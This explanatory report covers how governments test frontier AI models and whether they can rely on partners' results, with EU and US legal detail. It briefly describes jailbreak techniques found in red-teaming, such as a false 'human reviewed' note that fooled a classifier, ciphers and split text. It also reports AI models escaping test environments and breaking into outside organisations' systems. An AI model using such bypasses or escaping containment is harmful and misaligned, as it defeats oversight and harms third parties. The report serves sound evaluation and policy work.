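# Why Governments Test AI Models Themselves Instead of Relying on a Partner's Tests

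## How governments test AI models, and what relying on a partner would mean

Government bodies test frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models currently available, mainly to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer systems. They also test whether its safeguards (refusals, filters and other measures that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests) still work when someone tries to get around them. Britain and the United States founded the first institutes for this work in 2023, and 11 jurisdictions now have one or something like it, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*. The institutes focus on largely the same models, because a few companies, most of them American, build them, but few governments accept another government's results in place of their own.

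The main testers have quite different powers. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before and after release, according to the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. It does so by agreement with the developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the civilian testing unit of the US Commerce Department, also works by agreement and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Under a presidential order of June 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity, judges which models have passed a classified threshold of hacking ability. The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models and can demand information from developers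 and penalise them. In China, providers of public-facing generative AI must undergo security assessments and register with the Cyberspace Administration, according to Carvao's *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*.

### What a test consists of

Testing starts with access to the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. With black-box access, a tester can only send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to each possible next word. White-box access gives a full view and lets the tester train the model further. Information can range from a basic description to the developer's own test results,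 and time from none before release to more than 20 working days. Governments do not automatically get the most access, information or time. For example, AISI and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from the American company Anthropic.

The most important kind of access for testing dangerous skills is to a version of the model without its safeguards. When the public version refuses a request, a tester learns little about what the model could otherwise do. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) therefore asks for a "helpful-only" model, one that its developer has not trained to refuse, along with the ability to switch filters on and off and regular talks with the company's engineers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving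 both bodies roughly this access. It says they had versions ranging from wholly unprotected to fully safeguarded, internal documents on which requests the safeguards should block, and live scores from the classifiers, the separate filters that watch for dangerous exchanges. CAISI's agreements also allow for testing in classified settings. Nobody can repeat tests of this sort with only the public product, so a government outside such agreements has no easy way to check them.

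AISI's 2024 paper describes four ways of measuring a model's skill. Automated question sets take little effort to run and cover many topics, with a second AI model marking the answers against experts' rubrics. Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal, such as finding a hidden "flag" in a target computer. In expert red teaming, specialists probe the model by hand. Human uplift studies compare people who have the model's help with people who have only another aid, such as a search engine. The institute planned to start with a few days of automated tests and, if something worrying turned up, move on to one to two weeks of testing with manual work, then several weeks of full expert probing. On that schedule, less than a week with a model allows only the automated tests.

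For example, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the Anthropic model, announced in April 2026, had a 73 per cent success rate on expert-level flag-finding tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The testers also ran the model through a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which they estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. It failed to complete a second simulation, built around industrial control systems.

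Testing safeguards is different because the tester assumes that the model knows something dangerous and tries to extract it. The government teams working with Anthropic found that a false note claiming that a human had reviewed the exchange could get past an early classifier. They also disguised harmful requests with ciphers, split forbidden text into innocent-looking fragments, and built a universal jailbreak (a technique that works across many harmful requests), which led the company to restructure its defences. These findings were useful to Anthropic, but a second government reading them later may be learning about a defence that the developer has since repaired or replaced.

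Testing ends with a report, often in a public version and a fuller private one. AISI tries to draft the methods, the baselines and the form of the expected claims before it receives the model, so that time pressure does less damage. The report provides measurements and a judgement rather than a certificate. The Mythos report contains no pass or fail, and it warns that the simulated networks had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show how the model would do against a well-defended target. In 2024 AISI called the science "too nascent" for certification. This complicates accepting a partner's result, because in most cases the partner has not issued a certificate that another government could accept.

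### The steps from independence to delegation

Cooperation between testers comes in degrees. In the table, government A has tested a model and government B might make use of the work.

| Step | What A provides | What B still does |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing methods | Test designs, software, advice on technique | Runs every test and draws every conclusion |
| Sharing results | Findings, in public or in confidence | Tests as before, knowing better where to look |
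| Joint testing | Its own testers' work on the same model, under a shared plan | Tests alongside A |
| Reliance | A result that B uses in its own decision | Decides, and stays free to test |
| Mutual recognition | Results or certificates that B has formally agreed to treat as equal to its own, and the other way round | Handles whatever the agreement leaves out |
| Giving up testing | All the test evidence B will have in that field | Acts on what A reports |

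Much of this vocabulary comes from medical regulation. *Covid-19 vaccines*, a safety manual from the World Health Organization, describes a range from independent decisions to mutual recognition. *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026), from the international forum of device regulators (IMDRF), defines reliance as an arrangement in which an authority gives "significant weight" to another's assessment but "remains independent, responsible and accountable" for what it decides. APACMed (2026), a trade body for medical technology firms in Asia and the Pacific, found governments still afraid that reliance would dilute their authority, although the frameworks leave the final responsibility with them. That fear fits mutual recognition better, because a government that relies on a partner can stop at any time, whereas one that has signed a recognition agreement has promised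 not to re-examine certain things.

AI testers have mostly used the arrangements in the top half of the table. In May 2026, AISI agreed to work with Australia's institute on good practice and to share research findings. In July, it published a joint assessment with CAISI of the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Both appear in AISI's running list of its work. The wider network of institutes agreed in February 2026 on principles such as reproducibility and transparency, but was still discussing what information its members should share, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026).

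The main argument for going further down the table is that it would reduce waste. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington research institute CSIS, argued that coordinated institutes could avoid duplicating research and save time, staff and money, though it added that collaboration also takes staff time. Another argument is security. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists the ways outside access can lead to a model being stolen or accidentally exposed. The paper is about private evaluators, but a government laboratory holding an unprotected model is also one more place it could leak from.

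Some writers suggest that institutes specialise. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy site, raises the idea of dividing the work by region or theme. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives a concrete example, in which one institute would focus on how models work internally and another on biological risks. On biology, the first institute would then be close to the last row of the table.

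Two governments can also fall into several rows at once, depending on the topic. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Looking ahead* (2025) sorts possible British–EU cooperation by topic. For incident reporting, the closest cooperation it envisages is a common registry, and the most distant is separate monitoring of very sensitive cases, such as cyberattacks on AI companies.

### An invented example

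In this fictitious example, country A has tested whether a model, M, helps with biological weapons. Country B must decide whether A's result is good enough to let M's developer offer it to the public in B. A's institute asked M 48 questions about laboratory procedures, and M got 24 right, or 50 per cent. Specialists averaged 60 per cent on the same test. A had decided beforehand that any score below the specialists' average would rule out the danger, so it announced that M gives no serious help with biological weapons.

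B cannot do much with that sentence alone. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) includes a checklist for reports on chemical and biological tests, which covers most of what the sentence leaves out.

B first needs to know which version of M was tested, because developers keep changing their models and the changes can matter. About a month after its first Mythos report, AISI described a newer checkpoint (a saved state of a model in development) that did better. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this checkpoint completed the corporate network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one, previously unsolved, in 3 of 10. Ten attempts is a small sample, but a partner relying on the April result would have believed that the model couldn't complete the industrial simulation.

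The score also depends on whether A left M's safeguards on. If A did, some of M's 24 failures may have been refusals. If 10 were, and M had instead answered those questions correctly, it would have scored 34 out of 48, or 71 per cent, well above the specialists. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a model tested only with its safeguards on can look less dangerous than it will be once someone finds a jailbreak.

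A tested the model in English, but most people in B speak another language. This may matter little for measuring the model's capabilities, since a determined attacker can write in English. It matters more for the safeguards, because refusals that hold in English may fail in another language, and A's test provides no evidence on whether they do.

The effort behind a test is harder to judge from outside. Testers use the term elicitation for drawing out a model's full ability with better prompts, tools, extra training or more computing time. AISI reported in mid-2026 that raising the limit on computing changes the ability that a test measures, and in the Mythos simulations performance was still rising at the highest budget it tried. If A had shown M completing a dangerous task, B could accept the finding without knowing much about how A got it. But a finding that M *cannot* do something is only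 as reliable as the effort behind it. B can therefore trust a partner's warnings more readily than its reassurances, but B would need the reassurances to skip its own test.

Finally, B may question the pass mark. With 48 independent questions and a score of 50 per cent, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 48), or about 7 percentage points, which gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 36 to 64. The specialists' score of 60 falls within that range, so A's test does not clearly separate M from them. B may also think 60 is the wrong threshold. If B is worried about amateurs, and amateurs with a search engine score 40, then M's 24 correct answers are a warning because M scores higher than they do. B could accept A's measurement and reject A's conclusion, but it would still be relying on A for the measurement.

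Some details of a test, including the questions themselves, are too dangerous to publish, so B would have to ask A for them. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave such details out of public reports, show them to an independent body such as an AI safety institute, and publish that body's statement. Several developers already share many details of their evaluations with national institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). But A may not be free to pass those details on to B, because they may contain the developer's trade secrets or A's own intelligence. Even with full disclosure, the two countries' laboratories would need to test models in compatible ways. In July 2026 AISI reported that the international network was working on how to make evaluations comparable, including the settings under which a model produces its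 answers and the criteria for scoring them.

### Why governments test for themselves, and how to judge their objections

Governments give three reasons for not leaving testing to a partner. One is a legal duty or power. The AI Office is responsible for enforcing a European statute, and Chinese law makes assessment a condition of offering certain services. But an agency that is allowed but not required to test a model can usually rely on someone else's test instead.

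National security is another reason. AISI has argued that state testers can draw on information and expertise that others lack, and CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* makes the same case for national institutes generally. Detailed knowledge of how a particular group might build a weapon improves a test, but governments hesitate to send such knowledge abroad, even to a partner.

Governments also worry about different risks. According to Carvao, China's assessments are closely tied to control of information and content, while the American proposals centre on national security, cybersecurity and safety. Even a flawless American test of hacking skill would not address a Chinese official's main concern. Close allies have more similar concerns, though language differences can still create a gap.

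Any of these reasons may be sound in one case and a pretext in another. Three questions help to tell which.

1. Does law or secrecy in fact prevent this government from using the partner's result?
2. Would that result leave out something this government must know?
3. Would the objection remain if the partner offered full methods, results and access?

In the example, B might say that its statute makes it responsible for public safety. That does not answer the first question, because B would still be responsible if it relied on A's test. B would need to point to a rule that excludes foreign evidence, or a secret that A cannot share. B's language would be a good answer to the second question, but it would justify a supplementary test of M's safeguards in that language, and hardly a repeat of all 48 questions. The third question is the most probing. Suppose A shares the questions and transcripts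 and lets B's staff sit beside its testers, and the developer agrees. B could no longer object that it lacks information, but it may still want to run the test itself. It could be doing so because a second team sometimes catches what the first one missed, and because B's experts will lose the ability to judge A's work if they never do any of their own, or it could be protecting a budget.

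## The European Union: legal powers and the wait for Claude Mythos

Of the governments that test frontier models, the European Union arguably has the strongest legal reason to run its own tests. Its AI Act lets the European Commission demand information about a general-purpose model, demand access to the model and fine the developer, none of which AISI or CAISI can do. But the Act mostly permits the Commission to use these powers rather than requiring it to, so the Commission can still rely on a partner's tests. The EU's best-known test so far also seems to have depended little on these powers. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September 2026 after months of talks with the company.

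### From classification to fines

The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, even if its headquarters are elsewhere (amended text in Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Companies have extra duties for models "with systemic risk", which Article 51 defines as models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model meets this definition if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

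A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments in its training text. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. Its developer would have two weeks to notify the Commission, and could argue that the model is less capable than one would expect from that figure. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example after an alert from the scientific panel, independent experts who advise the AI Office. Such an alert needs a simple majority of the panel, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The AI Office doesn't have to test anything at this stage, because the operation count is usually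 enough to classify the model.

Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act's preamble mentions "independent external testing" as one way to evaluate a model and does not restrict the tester's nationality. The developer can therefore use findings from AISI's pre-release tests in its own European paperwork, so British results can reach the AI Office without any agreement between governments.

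Under Article 91, the Commission may require a developer to hand over the records that the Act obliges the developer to keep, plus anything else the Commission needs to judge compliance. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) lets the scientific panel ask the Commission to make such a request if a third of the panel's members agree.

The power to test is in Article 92, and here the exact wording matters. In the current text, which the European Commission's *Article 92* reproduces, the AI Office "may conduct evaluations" after consulting the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives. It may do so to check whether a developer is complying with the Act, but only where the information from Article 91 "is insufficient". It may also do so to investigate systemic risks at the level of the whole Union, and then this condition does not apply. (The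 Act switches between "AI Office" and "Commission", but its definitions make them the same body for legal purposes, as Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* shows.)

If anything, the insufficiency condition favours relying on a partner's tests. Suppose the AI Office doubts a developer's account of a model's hacking ability, and the developer answers an Article 91 request with AISI's full private report. If the report settles the doubt, the office no longer has grounds for a compliance test, though it could still choose to test the model to investigate systemic risk.

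In July 2026, the European Commission adopted detailed rules for AI Office evaluations, which appear in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The rules allow the Commission to ask for a model's source code, its weights (the trained model's parameters), access to the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while evaluators interact with it. This access can match or exceed what the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

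Article 93, on corrective measures, contains the one clear case in which a partner's test cannot replace a European one. The Commission may ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a serious and substantiated concern. A British report isn't such an evaluation, however alarming it is, so the Commission would have to open its own, though it could use the British report as a starting point. Article 93 also lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and that clause doesn't mention an evaluation. In urgent cases, the July rules allow interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, on a provisional finding that the developer has broken the law.

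Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that this would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Article 101 also applies the 3 per cent ceiling to refusing information or access, although Christoph gives a ceiling of 1 per cent for those refusals.

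### Whether a foreign institute could do the testing

Article 92 also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. The experts must meet the criteria in Article 68, which include relevant expertise, independence from any AI developer, and the ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively, but not nationality.

Some of these experts may come from the scientific panel. Nationals of the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein must fill at least four-fifths of its 60 seats, which leaves up to 12 for people from other countries. The European Commission lists 11 such members, including two Americans, two Britons, two Canadians and one Chinese national. But panel members serve in a personal capacity and may not delegate their work. If a researcher from AISI joined, the Commission would get that person's judgement but not the use of the institute's laboratory.

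An institute could more easily serve as an expert from outside the panel. The July 2026 rules let the Commission find experts through an open call, keep a standing list of them, or hire them through ordinary procurement, which has its own limits on foreign bidders. The Commission must also consider an expert's ownership, governance and staff, which implies that organisations can qualify as well as individuals. The rules set no nationality condition. Christoph notes that few evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, so the Commission would have good reason to consider a body like AISI. The AI Office has taken up the question of who qualifies, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on it.

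Independence would be an obstacle, because the Commission must take into account any contract between the expert and a developer during at least the twelve months before the evaluation. Even if AISI's and CAISI's agreements with developers don't count as contracts, an institute that depends on Anthropic's goodwill for early access risks losing it by writing a harsh report on the company. Under the rules, the Commission weighs such ties, but they don't automatically exclude an expert.

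Confidentiality is harder to guarantee. Article 78 obliges everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, source code and security-sensitive information, and outside experts must accept the same duty. A foreign government agency could agree to this, but its own ministers, courts or intelligence services might have a right to see what it holds. A test of hacking ability could also reveal weaknesses in European systems that another state would like to know about. The Commission would have to judge whether the agency could keep its promise.

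But the same article allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries under a suitable confidentiality arrangement. AISI and CAISI may not count as regulators, since neither can give orders to a company, so the EU might need a separate arrangement with them. Negotiators could draft one without changing how the Act treats testing.

The Commission could also skip the appointment and use a foreign institute's report as evidence. EU courts generally let the Commission rely on lawfully obtained evidence from any source, and then assess its credibility. In *Dalmine* (2007), a steel tube cartel case, the Court of Justice accepted the use of interview records that Italian prosecutors had made for a criminal investigation.

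A partner's test results are harder to use when the Commission wants to fine a company, because the company must be able to answer the case against it. Under the July rules, the company has at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings and can ask for the documents they cite, with business secrets blacked out. A few named outside advisers may read the unredacted file, though in exceptional cases the Commission can hold a document back to protect whoever supplied it. The Commission could easily add AISI's public report on Mythos Preview to such a file. It would probably need AISI's consent to add the private version, and it could hardly add a classified American report at all.

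The EU's doctrine on delegating powers raises a broader objection. It goes back to *Meroni* (1958), in which an Italian steelmaker challenged a charge under a scrap-metal scheme. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let private bodies run the scheme. The Court annulled the High Authority's decision. It held that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers under its supervision, but not a discretion so wide that it amounted to making policy.

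The Court was more permissive in a 2014 case about ESMA, the EU's securities agency. Britain, then a member state, had challenged a law that let ESMA ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall) in an emergency. The Court upheld the law because legislators had attached detailed conditions to the power and courts could review its use.

Neither judgment stops the Commission from using a partner's test. AISI exercised no power over anyone when it measured Mythos Preview's hacking ability. The Commission would still decide whether that ability amounts to a systemic risk and what to do about it. The doctrine would become a problem if the Commission promised to treat every favourable CAISI report as proof that a developer had met its European duties. An American agency would then be deciding questions of EU law without any conditions set by EU legislators, and no EU court could review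 its work.

So the Commission can rely on a partner, but it probably can't create mutual recognition without a legal basis such as an international agreement. For high-risk AI systems, a category that includes certain biometric systems, Article 39 of the Act already allows testing bodies in another country to carry out assessments if the EU has an agreement with that country. The Act has no equivalent for general-purpose models.

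### National security stays with the member states

Britain and the United States can combine model testing with secret intelligence much more easily than the AI Office can. Under Article 4(2) of the EU Treaty, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Article 2(3) of the AI Act accordingly leaves member states' security powers untouched and exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

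The AI Office can still work on dangerous subjects. The Act's definition of systemic risk covers effects on public safety and public security, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents among the risks that developers must address. The office may therefore ask whether a commercial model would help someone make a nerve agent. But it cannot make a national intelligence service explain how a particular group is trying to make one, because Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU allows a member state to withhold information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests.

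France set up its AI institute, INESIA, in early 2025 under the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which serves the prime minister, and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate. It brings together the national cybersecurity agency and several public research and testing bodies. INESIA is well placed to design tests around French intelligence, but it cannot use the AI Act to make Anthropic or OpenAI provide a model, because only the Commission can enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. National market surveillance authorities can ask the Commission to do so.

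A thorough European test of a model's usefulness to terrorists might therefore need both the Commission's legal access and a member state's knowledge of the threat. But intelligence services usually share information on condition that the recipient doesn't pass it on without permission, so the French government might receive a British or American result that it isn't allowed to show to the AI Office.

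This weakens secrecy as a reason for the AI Office to repeat a partner's test. If AISI used British intelligence to build a biological test and can't share the details, the AI Office has less reason to trust the result, but its own test would lack that intelligence too. A member state's institute has a better reason to run a second test because it can draw on its own secrets.

### The wait for Claude Mythos

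Anthropic presented Mythos Preview in April 2026 and kept it from the general public because of its hacking ability. AISI tested the model and published results the same month, but the EU had to wait. In June, Pisonero Hernández reported that Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said at the time that requests for information and, "where necessary, access to models will become mandatory" once the AI Office's full powers took effect in August.

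Anthropic released Mythos 5 to approved partners in June, along with a public version, Fable 5. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the US government made the company suspend foreign users' access to both models that month and later lifted the restrictions.

The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August. From then on it could, in principle, have issued a decision demanding access by a set date, with a fine for refusal. Whether that would have worked for Mythos 5 is unclear, because the Act covers models on the EU market and Anthropic was supplying this one only to selected partners. If none of them was in the EU, the company could have argued that Article 92 did not apply. The AI Office also preferred to begin with discussions, which it called "technical compliance dialogues" in a document cited by Wilson Sonsini.

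On 10 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, announced that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) quotes Regnier crediting "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, and reports that ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. Accounts of the wait differ in their starting point. BDM's headline refers to five months of negotiations, which would place their start around the April announcement, but its article dates the talks from June. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) evidently counts from the June release.

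ENISA was already slightly behind when it began. According to BDM, it did not have Mythos 5.1, a version with better cybersecurity and biology skills that Anthropic had released to verified organisations on 1 September. Article 55 only sets out what developers must do and gives no regulator a right to test, though BDM presents ENISA's access as an application of it.

Regnier's wording suggests that the EU got Mythos 5 much as AISI gets its models, by asking a company that agreed. ENISA, the agency that received it, helps EU institutions and member states protect their networks and, unlike the AI Office, does not enforce the AI Act. It may want Mythos 5 partly as a tool, since defenders can use a model that is good at hacking to look for flaws in their own systems. ENISA could not do that with a British report on how the model performed in a simulated network. Some requests for access that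 look like repeated testing may therefore come from a wish to use the model.

### The information requests and the dispute over the Act's reach

The Commission first used its new powers in late August. On 26 August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had demanded information from some developers of the "most advanced" models. It asked how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The AI Office needs to know how much access a tester had before it can decide how far to rely on the results. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

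Virkkunen did not name any recipients until October. In an interview reported in Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), she said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms had received binding requests. Both American companies had admitted over the summer that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, and that Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations.

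Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies over these incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, says both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. Press accounts don't make clear whether the information requests were the August ones or a later round. Virkkunen spoke about the requests in Dublin the same day as the Euronews report. A few days earlier, she had told the scientific panel that one topic was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026).

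Lawyers then disputed whether the Act applied. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research, development or prototyping that are not yet on the market, and Article 2 also exempts research and testing before release. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Scannell added that the Act's drafters had never imagined agents escaping from a test, and called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat such an escape as putting the agent into service.

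An unnamed Commission official accepted part of this, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase but could do so if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. Euronews reported that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

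The comparison explains why the Commission wants the power, but it is weaker evidence that the Act grants it. The research exemption has an exception for testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a planned trial outside the laboratory, and an escape hardly fits that definition. Article 55 may offer a better argument, because it requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its use. Stanciuc mentions a similar theory from people familiar with the case, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. However, the duty applies only to models that the Act covers, so the Commission's power may depend on whether each model was already on the EU market when the incident happened.

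The dispute matters for how governments divide the work because AISI and CAISI often test models before release. If the exemption covers everything before a model reaches the market, the AI Office has no legal right to test at that stage. It would need the developer's consent or a partner's results. Developers can also act on a warning most easily before release, so European law may be a reason to rely on British and American tests for that period.

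The Commission kept asking questions through the autumn. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes a further request to both companies about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, a subject the scientific panel had discussed at a special meeting on 9 October.

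By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report that Stanciuc summarises. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission had therefore not begun testing models in this case. Its enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests that fines are some way off. According to Christoph, the Commission opened a case against X within months of gaining its powers under that law, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

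### What British and American results had already told the Commission

By May 2026 the Commission could learn a good deal about Mythos Preview from AISI's two rounds of simulated attacks. It could have used these findings to warn network operators, choose its questions for Anthropic or justify an investigation of systemic risk. Repeating the simulations on the same checkpoint would have added little.

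Mythos 5, however, was a later model. Mythos Preview had improved markedly in the month or so between the two British rounds of testing, so the spring results were a poor guide to the model ENISA received in September. This was a good reason to test Mythos 5, although AISI could have tested it just as well. AISI's simulations also left out active defenders, so ENISA needed a different test to find out how the model would perform against a well-defended European network.

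Other gaps concern subjects that matter more in the EU. The Commission's list of systemic risks includes harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, and AISI's Mythos results covered neither. Safeguards also need checking in the EU's 24 official languages. These gaps would justify supplementary tests, but not repeating a partner's work on hacking or biology.

Public information from the United States was less useful. CAISI published the total number of its evaluations, which gave the Commission no information about any particular model, and the Commission can't rely on classified results that it can't read.

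Most of the Commission's autumn questions were about how the companies behave, so no test of a model's abilities could have answered them. The Commission needed to know how well the companies contained their models, how many incidents had occurred and what the companies had changed afterwards. Foreign regulators could still have helped. Bot Mutiny, citing the news site Axios, reports that on 14 October the US Federal Trade Commission also demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the two authorities had a confidentiality arrangement of the kind that Article 78 foresees, they could compare the companies' answers.

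Supporters of stronger enforcement still see a need for European testers. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders in which The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Someone independent does have to check what developers report. But for a claim about hacking ability, that could be AISI, provided that it shares its methods and the developer lets the Commission see the evidence. The Commission would still need its own staff to judge AISI's work and cover what it left out.

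The letter's argument would be stronger if the Commission had reason to fear that a partner might stop sharing results. The American restrictions of June 2026 showed how quickly Europe can lose access to a model. But they applied to the models, so a European laboratory that depended on Anthropic for access could not have tested Mythos 5 while the restrictions were in force.

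## The United States: classified tests and the export order of June 2026

No American law lets a federal agency demand a frontier model and test it, as the AI Office can. Companies submit their models voluntarily, and an order of June 2026 classified the government's main test of hacking ability. That same month, the Commerce Department used export law to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models. Allied governments therefore can't read the most important American results, and the US government can interrupt their access to the models.

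### CAISI's agreements and remit

The Commerce Department founded CAISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in June 2025. At the time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The department told the renamed centre to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its remit does not include harmful manipulation or threats to fundamental rights, so the AI Office would still need to cover those subjects even if it had all of CAISI's results.

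Five developers have agreements with CAISI. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. The department also renegotiated the two older agreements, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI can test models before and after release and do research with the companies. It has done more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased in May. NIST says that developers often provide versions with reduced safeguards or none, and that evaluators from across government can take part. These evaluators regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of officials who work on AI and national security, so CAISI can draw on other agencies' secret knowledge of threats.

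The centre is small, however. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million and reports that AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. No statute sets out CAISI's role, and neither companies nor officials have a legal duty to act on its findings.

CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026, the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Chris Fall took over and resigned in July, leaving the head of NIST temporarily in charge, as Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) reports. By November the centre had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that its officials had recently been asked to report informally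 to a White House office. A government that relies on CAISI needs to know that the centre's scientists can deliver unwelcome findings, and informal reporting to the White House makes this harder to judge.

### The order of 2 June, clause by clause

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* is the full text of the order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Section 3, on frontier models, gives the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) 60 days to set up a new testing system. They must consult the Commerce Department through NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI.

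Section 3(a) calls for a "classified benchmarking process" to measure how good models are at advanced hacking. The agencies must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the clause neither includes nor excludes allied governments. Because the process measures only hacking, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers would fall below the threshold. CAISI would have to catch it under its own agreements.

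The NSA director makes the decision about each model. The director must consult several other officials, including the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but does not need their consent.

Section 3(b) provides for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer can also help choose the "trusted partners" who will receive the model early to help them protect critical infrastructure.

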